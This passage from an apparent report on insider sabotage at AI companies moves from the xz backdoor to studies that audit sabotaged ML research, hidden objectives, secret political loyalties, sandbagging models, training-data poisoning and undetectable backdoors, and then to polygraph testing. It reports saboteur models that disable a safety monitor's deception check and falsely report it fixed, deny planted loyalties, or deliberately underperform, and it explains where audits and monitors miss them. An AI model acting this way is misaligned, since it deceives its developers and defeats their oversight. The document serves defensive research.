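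Comparing the released xz package with the repository would have revealed a difference, as comparing two copies of Linux did in 2003. But the Linux copies were supposed to be identical, whereas release packages commonly include automatically generated files that the repository lacks. People who are used to harmless differences have little reason to investigate another. The comparison is much more useful if a project can automatically generate the release from its source and confirm that the result exactly matches the released package.

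The contributor's behaviour gave Freund evidence of intent. The backdoor caused errors and crashes on some systems, and the contributor spent several weeks publishing supposed fixes and discussing them on mailing lists. Freund thought these discussions made it less likely that someone had broken into the contributor's computer. Because the contributor appeared to be involved, Freund reported the problem to Debian's security team and then to a group of Linux distributors, rather than to the xz project. One of the distributors notified CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Delalande (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux patches that involved the same person.

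Luck played a large part in the discovery, because Freund might have had no reason to look if the backdoor had been faster and more stable. He also found that it did not run under some of the conditions an investigator would use to examine it. Few distributors had adopted the affected versions, and most of those had included them only in test releases, but wider adoption could have followed within months.

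### Standing, speed and the signal that gave each attack away

| Case | Standing of the person responsible | Time to discovery | What gave it away | Did review catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Intruder using a trusted developer's name | About a day | No approval record, and no match in the master copy | No |
| Linux, 2020 | Apparent newcomers using false names | Before acceptance | Reviewers' objections, not always to the planted bug | At least partly |
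| PHP, 2021 | Intruder using two maintainers' names | A couple of hours for the first change | Conspicuously malicious code | Yes, after it entered the code |
| xz Utils, 2024 | Trusted contributor who could publish releases | About a month after the first release | Slow logins and memory errors | No |

The xz backdoor, the work of the most trusted attacker, lasted longest. Four cases can't prove that trust was the reason, and the xz backdoor was also the most elaborate of the four. But trust helped, because a contributor who can publish releases has less need to get a change past anyone else. The intruders of 2003 and 2021 only posed as trusted developers, and the deception failed once someone asked whether those developers had really made the changes.

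The deliberate flaws that reviewers caught came from apparent strangers or were in conspicuous code. Trusted people may also have planted backdoors that nobody has found. If so, being trusted helps a saboteur more than these cases suggest.

### How far these cases apply to an AI company

The xz contributor needed about two years to gain the access that an AI company may give a new engineer within weeks. A saboteur on staff would therefore resemble that contributor more than the supposed newcomers whose patches the Linux maintainers rejected. Colleagues would know the saboteur personally and would probably have seen much of their honest work.

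A company, however, knows who its employees are. No one appears to have established who Jia Tan was, and someone whose false identity is exposed in an open-source project can return under another. An employee risks dismissal and prosecution, as Davis Lu's conviction for sabotaging Eaton shows, and would find it much harder to return under a new name. These risks may deter some people, but only if records reliably show who did what. The PHP attacker had valid passwords, so a login alone is weak evidence of who made a change.

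Employers can also impose rules that volunteers might resist. One PHP developer worried that compulsory signatures would be an obstacle for occasional contributors. An AI company can require signatures from everyone and bar anyone from releasing a change they wrote. The second rule would have forced the xz contributor to deceive or recruit a colleague.

A company has far fewer outsiders looking at its code than an open-source project does. This matters more for investigating odd behaviour than for spotting flaws by reading the code, since nobody exposed the xz backdoor by reading the source. Freund could take the released package apart, and by the time he published his findings, one person had isolated the malicious code and another had written a script to detect affected systems. A customer who notices something strange about a commercial AI model can complain to the company, but usually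 can't inspect the weights or the training code.

Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, raised a similar concern about electronic voting machines after the 2003 attack. Their manufacturers kept the code secret, so a few examiners working in private would have to catch any backdoor as subtle as the one in Linux. An AI company's internal reviewers are in a similar position, but the code they review changes every day.

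Comparing copies should work better inside a company than in open source, because the company controls every copy and can treat any difference as an incident. But odd behaviour is harder to interpret in AI development. A failed login normally takes about the same time on the same computer, so an extra half second stands out. Training runs are slower and less predictable, and engineers are used to faulty hardware and unexplained dips in performance. Freund traced a small delay to its source although security was not his speciality, but an AI engineer with a deadline might restart the run instead. A company could record what normal runs look like and give staff time to trace the exceptions, though most would be harmless.

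Someone who traces a fault to a colleague's code also needs a safe place to report it. Freund could report the xz backdoor to Debian's own security team instead of to the xz project. At an AI company, bug reports may normally go to the person who owns the code, which would warn a saboteur and give them time to remove the evidence.

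## An experiment on auditing sabotaged machine-learning research

Sabotage can also target the conclusions of research. For example, a researcher testing a safety method for a company could deliberately make it appear not to work. The company may then drop the method, even though nobody has put malicious code into a product. Code review offers little protection, because the code can be correct while the experiment is badly designed, so an auditor has to judge the whole project. Two connected experiments from 2026 measured how well people and AI models do this, and how often they suspect honest work.

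### Two tests with planted flaws

*Auditing Sabotage Bench* (Gan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) contains nine machine-learning codebases, each with an honest version and one or two versions that researchers altered to change the main finding. The auditors, who knew that half the versions were sabotaged, estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed fixes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the AI auditors, with an AUROC of 0.77, and its first proposed fix was right in 42% of cases. People who worked with AI help for about two hours had an AUROC of 0.68, and their first proposed fix was right in 38% of cases.

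Those codebases came from published work, so an AI auditor might have known the true result from its training data. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, and add that earlier tests often limited the saboteur to small changes in code. Their team, which includes some of the same researchers, therefore started from ten new questions about AI safety. One researcher first tried to answer each question honestly, then repeated nine of the projects, three of them twice, aiming to reach a different main conclusion. This produced 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones. The researcher stood in for a future AI system that might sabotage research, but the results apply even more directly to a human insider.

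Twenty-five auditors did 104 audits of one project each. They had the project's final report, code, results, and a log of commands and file changes, along with two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use other AI tools and run as many experiments as they liked. After 90 minutes of active work, they gave a probability of sabotage and five specific guesses about what was wrong, each with a fix. They knew that each project had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. Reasonable errors that left the main conclusion intact did not count as sabotage, so auditors had to judge whether the conclusion was wrong and whether someone had made it wrong on purpose.

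### How well people did

The auditors' AUROC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), which is not clearly better than guessing, though the true figure could be as high as Gemini's on the earlier test. The auditors' median probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged projects and 40% for honest ones. A company that acted on every probability of 50% or more would have flagged 30 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones.

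Acting only on strong suspicions would not have helped much. At a threshold of 70%, the auditors flagged 12 sabotaged cases (22%) and 10 honest ones (20%). Answering "50%" every time would have produced a slightly smaller average squared error than the auditors' estimates did.

Finding the specific flaws was even harder. The researcher had planted 33 flaws, 17 of them major, meaning that the conclusion would stay badly distorted until someone corrected them. On average, a single audit had a 17% chance of fully identifying a given flaw. Auditors did somewhat better on major flaws (21%) than on minor ones (13%), but 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged projects didn't even partially identify a major flaw. Shenoy and colleagues also compared each sabotaged report with its honest counterpart and found almost no relationship between how far the sabotage had shifted the conclusion and how suspicious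 the auditors were.

Auditors who found one flaw did not reliably find the rest. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none noticed the other two major flaws. A manager who corrects only the flaw the auditors found may still be relying on a false result.

Adding auditors may help more than giving each one more time. The AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the increase could be due to chance. When Shenoy and colleagues pooled three people's 30-minute reports, the group earned 39% of the possible credit for major flaws, compared with 25% for one person's 90-minute report. To get that benefit in practice, someone would have to pick the right diagnosis out of fifteen guesses. The auditors' confidence was a poor guide, with a median of 30% for fixes that matched a planted flaw and 20% for those that didn't.

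### How well AI auditors did

The newest models probably did better than people. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUROC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the planted flaws, while GPT-6 Astra had an AUROC of 0.74 and identified 26%. Neither model could run experiments, and unlike the people, neither was told the right answer after each audit. But the people could use only AI tools released by June 2026, which excluded both models.

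The differences are large but uncertain, because ten projects are too few to rule out chance. Shenoy and colleagues had also used four of the projects to develop the AI auditors' instructions, which could have inflated the models' scores. But the gap was wider without those four projects, with Fable 5.1 scoring 0.79, Astra 0.75 and people 0.51.

The more capable of the nine models in the study found more of the planted flaws, but general capability was less strongly related to AUROC. If that pattern holds, as models become more capable they will improve faster at finding a project's flaws than at telling whether someone intended them. However, nine related models are weak evidence for a trend.

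Combining audit reports helped but left serious gaps. Each model audited every project twice, with different instructions, and pooling Fable 5.1's two reports raised its credit for major flaws from 44% to 56%. Pairing one of its reports with a person's gave 52%, so a second run of the model helped at least as much as 90 minutes of a person's time. All the human and AI reports together still failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws, and they missed five of the major ones entirely.

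### Ordinary mistakes in honest research

Auditors suspected honest projects partly because those projects contained real flaws. The honest researcher in the second experiment had limited money and little time for checking, as researchers usually do. The resulting records included errors, abandoned attempts and debatable choices of method, any of which could look like sabotage to an auditor who had been told to expect it half the time. In 36 of the 49 audits of honest projects, the auditor put the chance of sabotage at 30% or more. Ordinary mistakes in honest code had also made auditors over-suspicious in *Auditing Sabotage Bench*.

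The intent behind a poor research choice is especially hard to judge. A researcher may test a method under unsuitable conditions because they don't know better, have run out of budget, or want it to fail. The code and results can be identical in all three cases. The PHP backdoor was easier to judge because, unlike nearly every bad experimental decision, it had no innocent explanation.

Published research contains plenty of honest errors to compare with sabotage. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases in which a scientific paper and its code disagreed about something that mattered to the method, taken from complaints on GitHub and reports by people who had tried to reproduce the work. Such conflicts can arise when one person writes the code and another the paper, when authors simplify a description, or when they change the code without updating the text. *ReproBridge*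 (2026) gives an example in which the paper states a learning rate (the size of the steps a model takes in training) of 0.0001 and the code uses 0.001. A tenfold discrepancy like this could easily be a slip, though an auditor looking for sabotage would naturally focus on it. An automated analysis for the same project flagged 238 contradictions between papers and code, but nobody has checked them by hand.

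Reviewers also miss many of these errors. The best of the 22 models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found only 46.7% of the 92 conflicts. Human reviewers for scientific journals have similar trouble. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes a study in which reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found on average no more than about three of nine major errors planted in a paper. *The Peer Review Process* recounts a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn in which no reviewer found more than five of eight errors.

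AI reviewers can do better on planted errors, but their false alarm rate is unknown. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. This suggests that reviewers should check a paper against a list of what it ought to contain. The best system made 512 comments, about seven for every planted error it caught. Some of the other comments may have pointed out real mistakes in the original papers, but Litvak did not check.

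An unexpected result is also weak evidence of sabotage. Before six of the honest projects, three or four researchers predicted the answers to the main questions. Weighted by importance, only 40% of their predictions were fully correct. A company that investigated every surprising result would therefore spend much of its time investigating honest research.

### False alarms at realistic base rates

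Both experiments had a far higher rate of sabotage than any company is likely to face. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, and auditors behaved as they did in the experiment, only 1.6% of projects flagged at the 50% threshold would involve sabotage, or about 63 false alarms per detection. The auditors would still miss nearly half the sabotage.

To compare auditors fairly, a company would need to set each one's threshold to catch the same share of sabotage. A model that the National Research Council used for polygraphs makes this possible. It assumes that suspicion scores for the innocent and the guilty form two bell curves of equal width, with the guilty curve further to the right. The AUROC then determines how far apart the two peaks are:

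**distance between peaks = √2 × z(AUROC)**

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left, and distances are in standard deviations. For an AUROC of 0.77, the peaks are about 1.04 apart. A threshold that catches 80% of sabotage must be 0.84 to the left of the peak for sabotaged projects, which is only 0.20 to the right of the peak for honest ones. About 42% of honest projects score above that threshold.

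The table applies the same steps to the main results, then the formula for false alarms per detection. Its last three columns are calculated from the reported AUROCs and are not findings of either study.

| Auditor | AUROC | Honest projects flagged when the auditor catches 80% of sabotage | False alarms per detection if 1 project in 1,000 is sabotaged | If 1 in 100 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, altered codebases | 0.77 | 42% | 520 | 52 |
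| People with AI help, altered codebases | 0.68 | 57% | 710 | 71 |
| GPT-6 Astra, new projects | 0.74 | 47% | 590 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, new projects | 0.73 | 49% | 610 | 61 |
| People with AI help, new projects | 0.59 | 70% | 870 | 86 |

The bell curves are a simplification, but they fit the human data reasonably well. At a threshold of 30%, people caught 82% of the sabotage and flagged 73% of the honest audits, and the model predicts 72%. The results are also in line with the National Research Council's own table, which gives 452 false alarms per detection for an AUROC of 0.80 and 634 for 0.70, at the same sensitivity and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. (The formula gives 674 for 0.70, so the printed figure is slightly low.)

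With an AUROC of 0.77, a stricter threshold that catches only 20% of sabotaged projects would also flag about 3% of honest ones. If 1 in 1,000 projects is sabotaged, roughly 150 honest projects would be flagged for each sabotaged one caught. This estimate relies on the far end of the bell curves, where the experiments have almost no data. In the second experiment, only two audits gave a probability of sabotage of 90% or more. Both projects were sabotaged, but two cases are too few to establish that probabilities this high are reliable.

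A second audit is less effective at ruling out false alarms than a second reading of a code change. Suppose Gemini screens 1,000 projects, one of them sabotaged, at the 80% setting, and people then audit every flagged project using the 50% threshold from the second experiment. If their errors are independent, about 145 honest researchers remain under suspicion, and the chance of catching the saboteur falls from 80% to 44%. More than 600 hours of auditing reduces the false alarms per detection only from 520 to about 330.

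An audit that finds a real flaw in an honest project is still useful, so AI audits are easier to justify as a check on the quality of research than as a test of the researcher's loyalty. The fixes that an audit suggests need checking, since a wrong one could damage a sound experiment. Of the 259 fixes that people proposed for sabotaged projects with a stated confidence, 195 did not match a planted flaw, and Shenoy and colleagues could not tell how many of those would still have been useful.

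### Limits of the experiments

One person produced all 12 sabotaged projects in the second experiment, and two of them were nearly identical. A different saboteur might have been much easier or harder to catch. The same person had already done the honest version, so they knew which conclusion to avoid. This knowledge seems to have mattered, because in seven of the ten sabotaged projects with recorded plans, the researcher added major flaws that they had not thought of before seeing the honest result. An employee sabotaging a new experiment would know less about what the honest result would be.

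The auditors also had an advantage because the researcher had to sabotage every assigned question, while an employee could wait for a suitable one. Shenoy and colleagues looked separately at the two attacks that the researcher had expected to be hardest to catch. No person or model identified any of the flaws in them, although people were at least as suspicious of those projects as of the others. With only two attacks, this is weak evidence at most.

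The auditors also did not know the researchers and worked from records. They earned no bonus for a correct verdict, and many had little experience of AI safety research, though the study found no clear link between experience and success. A company's own auditors could ask the researcher why they had rejected a better method, and compare the project with that person's earlier work. Neither experiment tested whether this would help, and even an honest researcher might have no good explanation for a poor decision made months ago.

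Auditors might catch more sabotage by testing the research themselves. The AI auditors in the second experiment could not run any code. In *ResearchArena*, another 2026 benchmark that Shenoy and colleagues cite, AI monitors caught more sabotage when they could run and probe what the researcher had produced. Shenoy and colleagues also suggest that an AI system repeat an experiment without seeing the original results, then use its own findings in the audit. A company could have a second researcher repeat its most important experiments in the same way. If the two sets of results disagreed, at least one would be wrong, and the company would know to delay any decision that depended on them.

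## Auditing trained models for planted loyalties

A model can be disloyal even if every line of the code used to train it is correct. People write the instructions that determine what a conventional program does, and a colleague can read them. A language model acquires its behaviour from training data, so the same code can produce a trustworthy model from one dataset and a compromised one from another. Nobody can read the model's weights like source code, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned data leaves no obvious traces in them.

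A saboteur may need very little poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In a training set of 100 trillion tokens, those documents would account for about three tokens in every billion. The most capable models are much larger and might need more. But someone reading random samples by hand would probably miss the malicious documents even if there were a thousand times as many.

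Auditors therefore have to examine the trained model as well. In a black-box audit, they can only send it messages and read its replies. In a white-box audit, they can also examine its weights and the internal calculations behind each reply. Researchers test these methods with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

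### Finding a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, March 2025) describes a game in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores by exploiting faults in how its answers were graded, and it had been trained to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

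Winning the game depended on access to the model's internals and its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) showed this by repeating the game with an AI investigator and comparing the tools it could use. A company's own auditors can have both kinds of access, unlike its customers. Asking the model directly was much less useful. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning had a 0% success rate in the original research, although *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes its success as mixed.

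Anthropic's AI investigator found the objective in only 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many copies and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers also used this game to develop the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the best tool, which used another AI model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue.

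The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Tools for examining a model's internals helped mainly with models that were already easier to audit. On the hardest group, no tool improved the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Auditors of a sabotaged model wouldn't know which kind they had, or whether there was anything to find. Every model in this test had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

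### Saboteurs and innocent models

Two other games included innocent models and had almost opposite results. Anthropic ran one to test its pre-release audit of new Claude models. Anthropic uses Claude to help develop later versions, so a model that worked against the company could damage its successors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe five versions of an internal Claude model, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. One saboteur, assigned to repair a crashing safety monitor, stopped the monitor from looking for deception and then reported the problem fixed.

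An automated auditor tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model. Random guessing would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five correctly, but the result comes from only one auditor and five models.

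The automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, including that of the other two. But its overall report omitted these warnings, and the average scores hid them among thousands of conversations in which the models misbehaved in other ways. The human auditor found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

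The saboteurs were hard to detect partly because even the innocent models misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic had released. Treutlein and colleagues say that the scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the innocent models had behaved as well as the released ones. A company can make such comparisons more informative by keeping an earlier model it trusts as a baseline.

The saboteurs were also easy targets because the researchers had not trained them to hide. All three sometimes did things that were clearly deliberate. A model that only made its work slightly worse would be much harder to catch, since each flaw would look like an honest error. Auditors would have to compare its average performance with what it should achieve, and Anthropic has not seen its automated auditors do this effectively. A model might also recognise the audit and behave well until it was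 over.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly an audit can go when someone is trying to defeat it. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, and an insider could train a model to do it so that the company underestimates how dangerous the model is. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three of the rest.

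The people who prepared the models had given them harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. Some of these triggered false alarms in a lie detector that read the models' internal calculations. A real saboteur would be unlikely to plant quirks in models they hadn't sabotaged, but ordinary models have many quirks of their own.

The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than guessing. But retraining did remove the sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. Retraining sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to identify the ones that were. A company that mainly wants an accurate test result could retrain every model this way without deciding which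 ones to suspect.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a secret loyalty to a certain politician in three openly available Qwen models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action in about 70% of test conversations. They almost never did this when the views would help a different politician, and they otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

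The loyalty planted in the Qwen models was more flexible than an ordinary backdoor, where the attacker chooses both the trigger and the resulting behaviour in advance, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. Many different conversations could activate the loyalty, so auditors could not search for a particular phrase.

The static tests used five techniques, each with ten prewritten prompts that the researchers ran three times. When the prompts reflected no knowledge of whom the model favoured, the detection rate was 0%. This was true even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. Across the three models and three levels of knowledge, that makes 1,350 responses without a detection. Knowing the politician's name helped somewhat:

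| Technique, when the auditor knew whom the model favoured | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Write the start of its answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Write the start of its private reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Have it continue a text outside the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Have it write both sides of a conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |

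These rates are for single responses, and an auditor can ask more than once. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 questions would reveal it 96% of the time. Recognising the revealing answer would be harder. Lamerton and Roger checked every apparent detection by hand against a description of the behaviour they had planted, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

Models without planted loyalties can also appear to have them. In a separate test, an automated auditor was given the politician's identity and the activating conditions, and it drew out the planted behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training, probably because extreme prompts encourage extreme replies.

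Auditors can correct for this by repeating the test with other names. When Lamerton and Roger ran the static tests with full information about the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% of responses showed loyalty to the right politician, and 4% to 8% showed loyalty to each of four others. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* also recommends testing each plausible beneficiary against matched controls.

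Planted loyalties are difficult to test for because there are so many combinations of beneficiary and activating condition. A company that suspected 50 possible beneficiaries and 40 possible conditions, and tested each pair with 20 automated conversations, would need 40,000 conversations. It would still fail if the real beneficiary was not on its list. This weakens the argument in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that defenders benefit because each loyalty serves someone in particular. That helps defenders mainly if they already have a good idea who that is and when the loyalty activates.

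Lamerton and Roger used only black-box methods, and they think white-box methods may work better. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected earlier backdoored models using simple statistical tests of the models' internal calculations. It is not yet known whether those tests would also work on a model trained to evade them.

### Questioning a model and questioning a person

A model with a secret loyalty can deny it when asked, just as an employee who has committed sabotage can. Many of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built confessed when asked directly, but they rarely did so after the researchers trained them not to. An auditor who believed their denials would then have cleared nearly all of them.

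Attempts to make models more honest can also produce false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to make the models more truthful by adjusting their internal calculations, but the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have. The AI investigator pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Auditors can question a model in ways that no interviewer can question a person. They can ask the same question a thousand times without the model remembering earlier attempts. They can also write the first words of its answer and let it continue, or have it write the user's messages. These were the most effective techniques in two of the three settings in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which tested them on models trained to keep secrets. White-box methods worked better in the third.

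One of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning seldom revealed this. When the investigator could have the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator used this clue to find the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model. In Anthropic's exercise, one saboteur model was given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed" and continued, "I plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors." The auditor had not thought to try this during the exercise.

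White-box lie detectors are the closest equivalent to a polygraph, but they read the calculations that produce an answer, whereas a polygraph measures only bodily reactions. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argues for them in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* and says its early results suggest they are hard to fool. But the false alarms over double negatives show that a detector can respond to something other than deception.

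Unlike a human saboteur, who knows what they did, a model may have no information about its own planted behaviour, especially if training has only linked certain inputs to certain responses. Its denial would then be false but not a lie, so a perfect lie detector would not flag it. Even if a model discloses the behaviour, it probably can't identify the person who planted it, because its training need not have mentioned them.

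Wrongly suspecting a model also does less harm than wrongly suspecting an employee. The company may lose money while it investigates, but it can examine or retrain a copy of the model without damaging anyone's reputation. The harm is greater if managers then suspect the people who trained the model.

### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they looked for the loyalty in the training data. They made three datasets, in which 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the conversations were poisoned, and all three produced disloyal models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, then rated how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were, on a scale of 1 to 5. Of the conversations it gave the top rating, 5 of 7 were poisoned in the first dataset, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third.

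Samples of this size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of those conversations. It also gave the top rating to two clean conversations in each sample, a false-positive rate of about 2%. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable when one flag in three is correct. But if only one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, a monitor that caught 40% of poisoned conversations and had the same false-positive rate would raise about 500 false alarms for each one it caught.

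These poisoned conversations were also conspicuous because they openly encouraged extreme acts. A careful saboteur would use data that looked harmless. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, if both come from the same original model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this. This is especially concerning because companies increasingly train models on text written by other models. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, an attacker could also divide the poison between pre-training and post-training so that neither part looks suspicious alone.

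A saboteur might attack the monitor instead. The same agenda cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. The filter's general effectiveness fell so little that testers could have missed the change. A company can reduce this risk by putting different people in charge of the monitor and the data it checks, or by getting the monitor from another supplier.

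Searching the training data becomes easier once auditors know what they are looking for. If a model behaves strangely whenever a certain country comes up, they can search for the examples that mention it instead of reviewing trillions of tokens. This may be why searching the data was so useful in the game that Marks and colleagues designed. Banerjee and Aarne consider such targeted searches more feasible than general filtering, but still list them as an open problem.

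### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no test can catch every possible backdoor if certain widely held cryptographic assumptions are true. One of their backdoors uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The backdoored model answers differently from a clean one only when the input carries a valid signature, so an auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor.

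An auditor who could examine that model's internals might still notice that it checks for signatures. A second design hides the backdoor even from such an auditor, but the proof covers only certain simple types of model, not large language models trained in the usual way. Few insiders could build either, and the proofs don't establish how hard it is to find cruder backdoors. Still, the proofs mean that a clean audit can never completely rule out sabotage, however skilled the auditors are.

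### Signed checkpoints and data records

A company can depend less on audits if it can show how it made the model. During training, developers save snapshots of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a signed record for each checkpoint that lists the data sources, training settings and test results. If anyone later altered the checkpoint, it would no longer match its record. They also want auditors to test each checkpoint instead of waiting for the finished model. If a suspicious behaviour shows up in one checkpoint but not in the one before it, investigators can concentrate on what happened between the two.

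A complete record of training would include the weights and the data used at every step, which is probably impractical. For example, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up about 2 terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes. Auditors also can't rely on repeating the training and comparing the results, because two runs with the same code and data normally produce slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne suggest research into training methods that give the same result each time.

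For the data, they recommend recording the web address and date of each public text, which model generated each synthetic example, and every filter or edit applied. The company would keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in several places.

The xz backdoor showed that a valid signature doesn't prove a file was sound when it was signed. Similarly, an employee who prepares training data could submit poisoned examples through the normal process, and the records would correctly show the examples as approved.

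The records become much more useful after someone finds a poisoned file. Investigators can use them to find which models trained on the file and, as with code review records, who submitted it and what else that person worked on. This may narrow the suspects enough for a specific-incident test to be useful.

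## How accurate the polygraph is

A company that has traced a planted flaw to a few suspects could give each of them a polygraph test, where the law allows this. It could also use the polygraph to screen everyone with access to its models. Nearly all the research concerns investigations of a single event, in which the polygraph does much better than guessing but still makes many mistakes. The evidence on screening is much thinner and suggests lower accuracy.

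### What the machine records

A polygraph measures breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the electrical conductance of the skin while a person answers yes-or-no questions. According to the National Research Council, examiners assume that lying causes fear of detection or some other arousal, which changes these measurements. They therefore compare the person's responses to relevant questions, which concern the matter under investigation, with their responses to other questions.

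The result also depends on what happens before the test. In a preliminary interview, the examiner goes through the questions and may try to convince the person that the machine will expose any lie. Some examiners ask the person to lie about something trivial and then "detect" the lie, occasionally by trickery. The examiner also forms an impression of the person's honesty, which may affect how they run the test and read the results. Any accuracy figure therefore depends on the examiner and the interview as well as the machine.

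### Three ways of asking questions

The oldest method is the relevant-irrelevant test. The examiner mixes relevant questions such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?" with neutral ones such as "Is today Monday?", and takes a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of deception. But an innocent person can also react more strongly to those questions, because being accused of robbery is alarming.

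Comparison question tests try to solve this problem by including questions that should worry honest people too, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" The examiner expects most people to lie, or at least to feel unsure of their answer. In theory, an innocent person worries more about this question than about the relevant one, which they can answer truthfully, while a guilty person worries more about the relevant one. In another version, the examiner tells the person to lie when answering the comparison questions.

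Critics doubt that innocent people react this way. In *The Polygraph*, a debate published by CREST, a British centre for security research, one participant objected that a direct question about a murder provokes a strong reaction in guilty and innocent people alike. The same could happen at an AI company, where an innocent engineer would know that failing a question about sabotage could end their career, whereas admitting to stealing a stapler would not.

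Concealed information tests are designed to detect recognition instead of fear. The examiner asks a multiple-choice question about a detail that only the investigators and the culprit should know, such as whether a burglar entered by the front door, the kitchen door or a window. If someone denies knowing such details but keeps reacting most strongly to the correct answers, the examiner concludes that they are hiding something. With six options, a person who knows nothing has a 1 in 6 chance of reacting most strongly to the right one, and a 1 in 36 chance of doing so on two questions in a row. If the examiner asked five such questions and treated three matches as a fail, about 3.5% of people who knew nothing would fail by chance.

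A company investigating a planted flaw could ask which of six files the culprit had altered. This would work only if the company had kept the answer secret, because an innocent colleague who had seen the incident report would also recognise the right file. Keeping it secret is difficult when many engineers can read the history of the code. The method is also useless for screening, because without a known incident there are no details to ask about.

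Supporters of comparison questions point to the practical limits of concealed information tests. Honts, Thurber and Handler write in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (2021) that nobody has established how accurate concealed information tests are in real investigations, and that the tests missed many culprits in existing field data. Even in Japan, the only country that uses them widely in criminal investigations, examiners give only about 5,000 a year, covering 0.6% of criminal cases by the paper's estimate.

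### No bodily response is specific to lying

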